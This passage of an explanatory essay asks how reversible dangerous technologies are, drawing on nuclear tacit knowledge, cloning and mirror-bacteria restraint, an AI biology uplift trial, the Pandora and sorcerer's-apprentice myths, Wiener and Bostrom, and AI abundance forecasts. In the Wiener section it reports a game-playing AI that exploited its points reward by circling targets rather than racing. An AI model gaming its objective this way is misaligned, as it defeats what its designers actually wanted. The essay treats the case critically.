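| **Soviet Union** | 1945 | 1949 | Stolen description, but no experienced designers |
| **Britain** | 1947 | 1952 | Manual and staff from Los Alamos |
| **France** | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with design |
| **China** | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design |

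If written plans were enough, the later programmes should have been faster. But the dates are weak evidence that plans are not enough, because each of these countries also had to produce its own nuclear material, and nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain also had less money than the United States, and other government departments were slow to release skilled staff. Other evidence counts against the argument, since all five countries succeeded with their first test, and most of those that went on to build a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had.

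Pakistan's experience is better evidence, if the reports about it are true. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, adds that China reportedly also supplied enough uranium for two bombs. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the design, and in this case a shortage of material would not explain the delay.

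MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers there used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out some of the physics and only experience taught them when to trust the results. New designers took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers.

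Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress the judgement that only testing could teach. But colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that such judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

### How much would be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that forgetting would make nuclear weapons impossible. People would still know that a bomb can work, which the first designers did not. They could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry. There might also be a quicker route to a crude weapon, though nobody is known to have tried one. What a long halt would do is make rearmament slower and therefore easier to detect. American intelligence knew a good deal about even South Africa's small secret programme, as Mackenzie and Spinardi pointed out in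 a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

Dennis also thinks a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a weapons programme, but would make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. He adds that machines can make a skill unnecessary. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

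From the mid-1970s, Iraq's government bought much of the equipment it needed for a bomb from Western companies, but it still did not have one in 1991. An Israeli air raid on a reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a shortage of skilled staff explained much of the rest.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, questioned in 2007 whether the knowledge would disappear at all. He argued that it is spread over many specialties and changes form. This describes the American laboratories fairly well. After the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, their staff came to rely more on simulations and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. But Sims's objection works best for laboratories that stay open and give their staff new tasks, because a halt that closed the laboratories would leave nobody to adapt.

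A nuclear weapons programme can lose knowledge even while it is running. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the United States had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a material in some of its warheads. The factory had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning it cost about $69 million and delayed work on the warheads by at least a year. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that such knowledge can be lost within a generation, but it also shows that a rich country can recover it if the rest of its programme is intact.

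### Taking apart the whole system

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that to keep nuclear weapons, a country needs not just skill but also materials, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. A government that dismantled its bombs but kept everything else could soon rebuild them. Rearming would be much harder if the factories had closed, the experts had dispersed and the public had come to see the weapons as shameful. Ritchie therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, and accepts that a country determined to rearm whatever the consequences probably could.

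The end of American nuclear testing shows how such a system can decay even when a government tries to preserve it. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered officials to stay ready to test within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. But a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University found that the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos manager, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". In 2017 the Energy Department was more optimistic, planning on six to ten months for a simple test.

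South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished weapons and an unfinished seventh in February 1990. He told parliament about them only in March 1993, and by August international inspectors had confirmed that the programme was gone.

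This was a complete withdrawal, but South Africa did not uninvent the bomb. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts how the country had trained its own nuclear scientists, sending some to laboratories in the United States and Europe. Its civilian nuclear industry survived, and it still has highly enriched uranium, under international inspection. *Staying the Course* (Pretorius, 2024) explains that South African policymakers consider such inspection enough to make disarmament irreversible. They would give up the uranium and the right to enrich more only as part of a wider effort that included the nuclear-armed states.

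Gerhard Wisser, an engineer whose company had supplied South Africa's enrichment programme, later used some of the same skills to help make equipment for Libya's secret nuclear programme. He pleaded guilty in 2007. South Africa has stayed disarmed for more than thirty years mainly because its governments have not wanted to rebuild the bomb.

### Restraint without forgetting

People have left other technologies unused while keeping the skills to develop them. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people expected a cloned baby to follow. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and there is still no confirmed case. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Meanwhile the technique has improved. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000, and in 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys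 cloned by the method that produced Dolly.

The ban on cloning babies has held partly because few people want to break it. Infertile couples can have children in other ways, and most cloned animal embryos die before birth. A doctor who tried would also need egg donors, surrogate mothers and clinic staff, any of whom might reveal the attempt.

A related taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. He had hoped for fame, which required making the work public. Other scientists condemned him within hours, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

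Since December 2024 biologists have been trying to stop a technology before it exists. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms of the main ones. A "mirror" bacterium would use the opposite forms, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In the journal *Science*, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, called on researchers not to build one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

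The call to give up mirror bacteria is easy to follow for now because little would be lost. The scientists thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade, and they did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. It also helps that only a few laboratories have the relevant skills. The call will be harder to follow if mirror bacteria become cheap to make or seem likely to bring large profits.

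Restraint failed badly with biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

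Very few governments were capable of such a programme, but one of them valued the weapons and could hide the work, because the treaty provided for no routine inspections and many of the institutes also did civilian research. Cloned babies and mirror bacteria offer less to a government, and a scientist who made either would probably want public credit.

### Can AI teach the missing skill?

If practical skill is a barrier to making dangerous things, AI could lower it by coaching beginners. So far, countries have had to learn from people. Carrigan found that those with successful nuclear programmes almost always trained their own citizens, often sending the first generation abroad. After the Cold War, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile countries in large numbers, but this never happened. Intelligence agencies can watch scientists travel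 and train, but would find it much harder to notice someone learning from an AI model. A model's skills also spread easily, because anyone who copies the model gets them too.

AI models already do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they also help beginners do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Participants received no training except in safety. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well, with the models' safety filters switched off.

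Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with people using AI being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without it to 2.6 times as likely.

The AI group also showed signs of a modest benefit. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners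 learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

The trial tested complete beginners with models that are more than a year old, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or current systems. In September 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known kinds of weapons. The company uses these thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, so reaching one does not prove that a beginner could succeed in a laboratory. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

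## What do the stories of Pandora's box and the sorcerer's apprentice claim, and are they good guides?

People often mention Pandora's box, from which evils escaped for good, when they think a technology can't be withdrawn once it is released. When they think a technology's makers have lost control of it, they often mention the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchanted a broom to fetch water and could not make it stop. The first story implies that the only safe time to act is before a technology is released, while the second implies that people can use a dangerous power as long as they first learn how to stop it.

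### Pandora's jar

The oldest surviving account of Pandora's jar is in Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC. Prometheus had stolen fire for humankind. In revenge Zeus, the king of the gods, had a woman, Pandora, made from earth and water and sent her to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus had warned him to send back any gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus did not think of this until "the evil thing was already his". Pandora took the lid off a great jar, and countless plagues escaped over land and sea, leaving only Hope inside.

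In 1508 the Dutch scholar Erasmus retold the story in Latin and changed Pandora's *pithos*, a large storage jar, to a *pyxis*, or box. In Hesiod's version nobody forbids Pandora to open the jar, and Hesiod does not mention curiosity. Zeus meant the harm to happen, so it was an unintended consequence only for Epimetheus. That makes the story an odd match for leaded petrol or CFCs, whose makers wanted better engines and safer refrigerators.

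Scholars still disagree about why Hope stayed in the jar. The classicist M. L. West thought the jar kept hope safe for people, as a comfort, while Mark Griffith thought it kept hope from them, to make life more dreary. Griffith's reading is logical, since the evils harmed nobody while they were in the jar, which suggests that hope could help nobody from inside it. But people do have hope, and this difficulty bothered the reviewer in Prospect's *Is Pandora's box really the origin of all evil* as a child.

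The story is also hard to interpret because *elpis*, the Greek word translated as "hope", can mean any expectation, good or bad. A few scholars therefore think Zeus spared people the constant expectation of evil, though Greek writers used the word for good expectations about five times as often as for bad ones. Gravlee (2020), in *Hope in Ancient Greek Philosophy*, thinks Hesiod was probably ambiguous on purpose. Zeus describes his gift as an affliction that people will embrace with delight, and people often make the same complaint about hope.

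In another ancient version, by the fable writer Babrius, the jar holds blessings, which fly back to the gods when a foolish man opens it. The irreversible event in this version is a loss, like the extinction of a species, rather than the release of something harmful.

The historian Adrienne Mayor argues in the World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* that the myth is about foresight. Prometheus's name means "foresight" and Epimetheus's means "hindsight". She also says that hope usually meant wishful thinking to the Greeks. She compares Epimetheus to executives who promise great benefits from AI, and would rather listen to "Prometheans" such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned about it.

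Readers easily side with Prometheus because the poem shows that his warning was right. Epimetheus received only that one warning, whereas regulators receive many, most of which may be false, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 products. Prometheus also provoked the punishment by stealing fire, so he was not simply the cautious brother. Hesiod adds that Zeus, in the same anger, hid an easy living in which a day's work could feed a person for a year. Forecasts of AI-driven abundance describe a return to roughly that way of life.

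### The word that stops the broom

The story of the apprentice goes back at least to the second century AD. In *The Egyptian Miracle Worker*, Lucian satirises people who believe in magic and has a character called Eucrates tell the story. As a young man, Eucrates travelled through Egypt with a holy man, Pancrates, who could dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, say a spell over it and make it draw water and cook. Pancrates would not share the spell, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard its three syllables. The next day he told the pestle to carry water.

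The pestle filled the jar and kept carrying water. Eucrates cut it in two with an axe, and both halves fetched water. Pancrates came back, turned them into wood again and then vanished without a word. Eucrates says he can still start the spell, but the house would flood if he did.

Goethe changed the cause of the accident in *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), where the apprentice has heard the word that stops the broom but forgets it. When the water reaches the stairs, he calls for his master, who sends the broom back to its corner and says that only he may summon spirits. Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice in Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940).

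The master in Goethe's poem thinks beginners should leave magic to experts. Lucian's tale suggests that Pancrates should instead have taught both spells. He kept them secret, and the eavesdropper overheard only one.

The apprentice's attempt to stop the broom with an axe has real counterparts in the replacement of CFCs with HFCs and of PFOA with GenX, since both substitutes caused problems of their own. The master achieves withdrawal by stopping the broom, but both writers end the story before anyone has to remove the water or repair the damage.

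### Where the stories fit

The story of Pandora's jar fits lead in soil and many PFAS fairly well, because they will outlast everyone now alive, but it fits the ozone layer poorly, because the layer is recovering. Knowledge can also be lost after people have acquired it, as the recipe for Fogbank was.

The lesson of Pandora's jar, taken as advice not to develop a technology, is also easy to follow when nobody wants the technology. It suits mirror bacteria, which few people need, but it would have been terrible advice about penicillin, even though Fleming foresaw that bacteria would become resistant to it.

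The story of the sorcerer's apprentice advises learning how to stop a technology before starting it. That advice suits a technology with one operator who sees the harm quickly and wants it to end. The apprentice wants to stop the flood because it affects him directly. The Ethyl Corporation, by contrast, earned money on every gallon of leaded petrol, while the harm fell on other people's children. Chisso also knew how to stop, and could have shut down its process as soon as cat 400, one of its test animals, fell ill.

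Both tales also have a single culprit. Epimetheus could have kept the evils in the jar by sending it back, but a company that gives up a profitable product may see a competitor sell it instead. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, and no single command like the sorcerer's would stop them all at once.

Hesiod's story is a better guide to slow harm than Goethe's. The apprentice can see the water rising, but the diseases from Pandora's jar come silently, by day and night, because Zeus took away their voice. Yandell Henderson described the danger of leaded petrol in much the same way in 1925.

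### From Marx to the computer

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the apprentice's predicament to the sorcerer himself, comparing modern capitalist society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up. They were referring to economic crises in which factories produced more than anyone could buy. Because the sorcerer has lost control, no master is left to return, and Marx and Engels expected the workers to take over instead.

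The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied the story to computers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that people must remain in control of a machine because they built it. As evidence, he cited an IBM program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

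Wiener worried mainly that machines could act faster than people can follow, which could make them dangerous even if they were no cleverer than people. An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient falls over. Wiener wrote that if the apprentice had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

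Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong order. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

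Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

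This view was popular. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein but explained that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program. Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as an almost paranoid obsession and said that events had largely failed to justify them, though he admitted that computers had gone much further in handling information than Wiener had expected.

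Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on its having one, because the trouble can come from the subsidiary intentions. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while it crashed and caught fire. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Nobody wanted this behavior, though it followed from the reward the programmers had chosen.

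Samuel's account also fits today's AI less well than it fit the computers of 1960. Developers of a language model write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's answers, but they don't write the rules that produce those answers. They often can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) offers a modern version of Pandora's jar, in which people draw inventions like balls from an urn, one at a time, and cannot put them back. Bostrom describes most of the balls drawn so far as white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks people have avoided one mainly by luck.

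His example is the atomic bomb. It requires uranium or plutonium that only a large industry can produce, but nobody could be sure of this until physicists worked it out. If a bomb had needed only some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current, any angry person with a workshop could have destroyed a city.

The image is persuasive partly because of simple arithmetic. If each invention had a chance *p* of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in *n* inventions would be

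1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, this probability is 63% after 1,000 inventions and more than 99% after 5,000, and it approaches 100% as inventions continue.

But the calculation assumes that the risk is the same with every draw. Real inventions affect one another, as when a vaccine makes a virus less dangerous. If each invention made the next one 1% less likely to be a black ball, the chance of ever drawing one would stay below 10%, however many balls people drew. If inventions made one another more dangerous, ruin would come sooner. Nobody knows which is true, so the urn shows only what would happen if the risk were constant, not whether it is.

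People can also influence which inventions they draw. Governments and companies choose what to fund, and the biologists who oppose mirror bacteria want to prevent the development of something that looks like a black ball. Bostrom accepts some of this, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. David Manheim objected in 2020 that a civilisation might also collapse without any black ball, because its ordinary systems had become too complex and interdependent.

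Critics have objected most to Bostrom's remedy. He reasons that if one person could cause a catastrophe, only very effective policing everywhere could prevent it, and he describes a world in which everyone wears a device that films them constantly. He says safety might require this in the worst case, and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it. A tyranny with such tools would be very hard to reverse, so Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies here too.

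### The stories in the AI debate

In 2017 more than a hundred technology leaders wrote in a warning about autonomous weapons, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." In The Next Web's *What Greek myths can teach us about the dangers of AI* (2023), the closed jar stands for a neural network, whose developers can see what goes in and what comes out but not how it produces its output. The comparison fails in one important respect, because opening the jar let the evils out, whereas researchers look inside neural networks to make them safer.

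Pandora's story can also be used to argue against regulation. It supports caution before the box is opened, but once people believe the evils are out, it implies that regulation is pointless. Someone who took the story seriously in 1985 might have given up on the ozone layer, two years before countries agreed to protect it under the Montreal Protocol.

Wiener's version of the apprentice has lasted better because it describes specific faults that engineers can look for. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, notes how closely some of his passages match later discussions of AI risk. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold Goethe's poem in *Nexus* (2024) as a warning about AI, but he also criticized it. He argued that people gain dangerous powers by cooperating in large numbers, not as lone apprentices, and that it is no use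 waiting for a sorcerer to rescue them.

### Do metaphors change minds?

The best-known experiment on this question concerned crime rather than technology. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city and half that it was a "virus" infecting it, but the crime figures were identical. Those who read about a beast were about 18 percentage points more likely to suggest policing and punishment over social reform, and hardly any of them thought the metaphor had influenced them.

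Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce this in four experiments published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and they found an effect again with updated materials. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 review of many experiments found that metaphorical messages persuade slightly better than literal ones on average. So a single word probably has some influence, but much less than the 2011 result suggested.

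Metaphors may matter more to the people who write rules than to survey respondents, because a lawyer has to decide which existing law a new thing falls under. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool and a weapon, and set out how each could lead to a different policy. If the law treats AI as a product, for instance, its maker may be liable for defects. Maas didn't measure whether policymakers follow these analogies.

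Research on AI has produced similar findings. Over a year, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 12,000 Americans for a metaphor that described AI. The metaphors grew warmer and more human-like, and they helped predict who trusted AI. But this may be because people who already trust AI choose friendlier metaphors.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not test the stories of Pandora or the sorcerer's apprentice, so it is unknown whether those would have the same effects.

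### "It will backfire"

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to distrust such stories even when they are persuasive. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found three that recurred. Opponents said that a reform would make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). For example, they said that poor relief would create more poverty and that giving everyone the vote would end in tyranny. Hirschman thought the perversity argument appealed to people partly because it resembles old myths in which the gods punish human pride.

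He accepted that good intentions sometimes backfire, but complained that people use the argument too readily. Many side effects are mild, and some are welcome, such as the shingles vaccine's apparent protection against dementia. He also found that reformers had stock arguments of their own, including the claim that disaster will follow if nobody acts.

Both sides of the AI debate use the perversity argument. Critics say a technology meant to help people will escape their control, and opponents of a pause say a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Either side could be right, and calling the argument a cliché does not refute it. To be convincing, the argument needs a mechanism and an estimate of the effect's size. Economists have supplied both for the rebound effect.

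## What do forecasts of AI-driven abundance promise, and how well founded are they?

Several heads of technology companies forecast AI-driven abundance, a future in which AI makes most goods, services and knowledge very cheap and plentiful. They argue that if AI makes thinking cheap, other things would become cheap too. This mechanism is believable, and AI's recent results in mathematics support part of it. The forecasts are less well founded on how soon other things would become cheap, and least well founded on who would receive the gains.

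### The promises

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases and cure most mental illness. Cancer might fall by 95% or more, and people might live to 150.

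Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology and that biologists could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If a lack of ingenuity is slowing biology down, millions of ingenious AI systems should speed it up. He expects AI to speed up these discoveries about tenfold but doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond.

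His reasoning does not fully support some of his figures. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% cut he predicts would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the current trend. His case for a lifespan of 150 rests partly on the doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century, which happened mostly because fewer children died. He acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem.

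Amodei is less confident about poverty, because intelligence does not overcome corruption and weak institutions as easily as it might cure a disease. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the second figure is close to China's present income.

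In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026 and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots that could mine, drive trucks and run factories would build more robots, and the cost of AI would fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses.

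Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, goes furthest, predicting that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money will eventually stop being relevant, with a "universal high income" for everyone. He has not explained how this income would work, according to Fortune (2026). He has also advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter" (quoted in full by Barchart).

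That advice is poor even for someone who thinks Musk is probably right. Someone who saves unnecessarily has missed some holidays, but someone who needs savings and has none cannot get the working years back. Savers can still spend the money later, just as the town in the earlier example could still drain its marsh later if it left it alone at first.

### Keynes and the free electricity

The economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" similarly predicted that within a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as well off and might work fifteen hours a week. He was right about income. At 2% a year, roughly the American average since 1880, income per person grows about sevenfold in a century. But full-time workers in rich countries still usually work more than 35 hours a week. People took some of the gain as longer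 education, holidays and retirement, and spent most of the rest on things few people had in 1930, such as air travel and central heating.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the other famous promise in 1954, when he told a group of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected people to live much longer as scientists came to understand ageing. Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which is not yet a commercial power source. Either way, fuel is only a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Even if uranium were free, someone would have to pay for the reactor, the staff and the power lines.

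Altman borrowed Strauss's phrase when he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. His prediction may prove more accurate than Strauss's, since many telephone companies have stopped charging for each minute of a call. But cheap calls did not by themselves make the people talking any richer, and it is unclear whether cheap AI would make its users richer.

### Weak links

AI could raise output by doing office work at very low cost, making discoveries that improve other technologies, and controlling robots that do physical work. The main limit is that most products need many kinds of work, and those that stay slow or expensive hold back the rest. The economist Charles Jones calls these weak links, and his paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

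Suppose that half of the work in an economy is done at a computer and half by hand, and that

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ *A* + ½ ÷ *B*)

where *A* is the amount of computer work and *B* the amount of manual work, both compared with today. The formula gives the two kinds of work an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This means that if computer work becomes 10% cheaper relative to manual work, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to manual work.

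If AI makes computer work free and unlimited, ½ ÷ *A* shrinks to zero. Output becomes 1 ÷ ½ = 2, so it only doubles, even though half of all work is now free. If everyone who used to work at a computer took a manual job and did it equally well, *B* would double too and output would quadruple. A country's gain therefore depends partly on whether workers such as accountants can move into manual jobs such as plumbing.

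The gain in output depends even more on the elasticity. At 0.8 instead of 0.5, free computer work would multiply output by 16 without anyone changing jobs, and at 1 or above, output would have no ceiling. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and nobody has measured the elasticity well. People who expect a boom and people who expect very little may therefore agree about what AI can do but disagree about the elasticity.

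Output grows most when the last weak links are removed. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, making 90% of the work free multiplies output by 10, and making 99% free multiplies it by 100. Jones therefore concludes that growth could "explode — but slowly". In his simulations to 2160, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but weak links delay the effect for decades.

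Jones also takes seriously the possibility that AI will change growth very little. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Each of these may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. Although computers are now everywhere, their share of business income has been only about 3% to 4.5% in recent decades, because their prices fell as quickly as their use spread.

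Weak links can protect workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. They also do other tasks, which become more valuable when scans can be read faster. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

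### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones is also a co-author of the most explicit recent attempt to put numbers on AI's economic effects, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI takes over some cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere. The researchers assign no probabilities to their three scenarios, which give these results for the United States at the start of 2030:

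| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all work done with AI** | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| **Economic growth per year** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI** | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI** | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
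| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Labour's share of national income** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work, more than doubles productivity on each task it is used for, and creates no new tasks for people. Electricians and carers do well because the economy needs more of them and office workers are slow to retrain.

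The researchers make clear that these results come from their assumptions. They use the same elasticity of 0.5 as the formula above. They leave out recessions, catastrophes, politics and robots, and the omission of robots is largely why they stop at 2030. Average wages depend heavily on how quickly investors supply new machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than it would be without AI, but 9.2% lower if capital responds a third as strongly.

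The model gives little support to the idea, central to Amodei's and Altman's forecasts, that AI will enrich people mainly by speeding up discovery. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research leaves the stock of useful ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because discoveries take decades to accumulate and laboratories still need physical work. The 15% growth comes from cheap office work and heavy investment. Korinek and colleagues think they have probably understated the effect of research, because new ideas do not improve AI in their model.

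Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. The researchers state that their views are their own, and a forecast of 18% unemployment among office workers is unlikely to help sell AI. But the paper and Jones's presentation share an author and much of their reasoning, so they are not two independent findings.

### What AI has speeded up so far

Mathematics is the optimists' best evidence. Altman's prediction for 2026 has come true. The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Many other results in computer science had relied on this assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month and said its model had found the central algorithm without human input. In November OpenAI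 released an AI-generated proof of how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had pursued this question for decades.

Mathematics also has unusually few weak links. Nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check a proof. These results show that AI can supply the ingenuity that Amodei wants for biology. They are much weaker evidence for his timetable, because a drug that AI designs quickly still has to go through trials. He points out that regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in nine months and that very effective drugs need smaller trials. That is a fair reply for vaccines, but a trial of a drug against ageing may have to run for many years.

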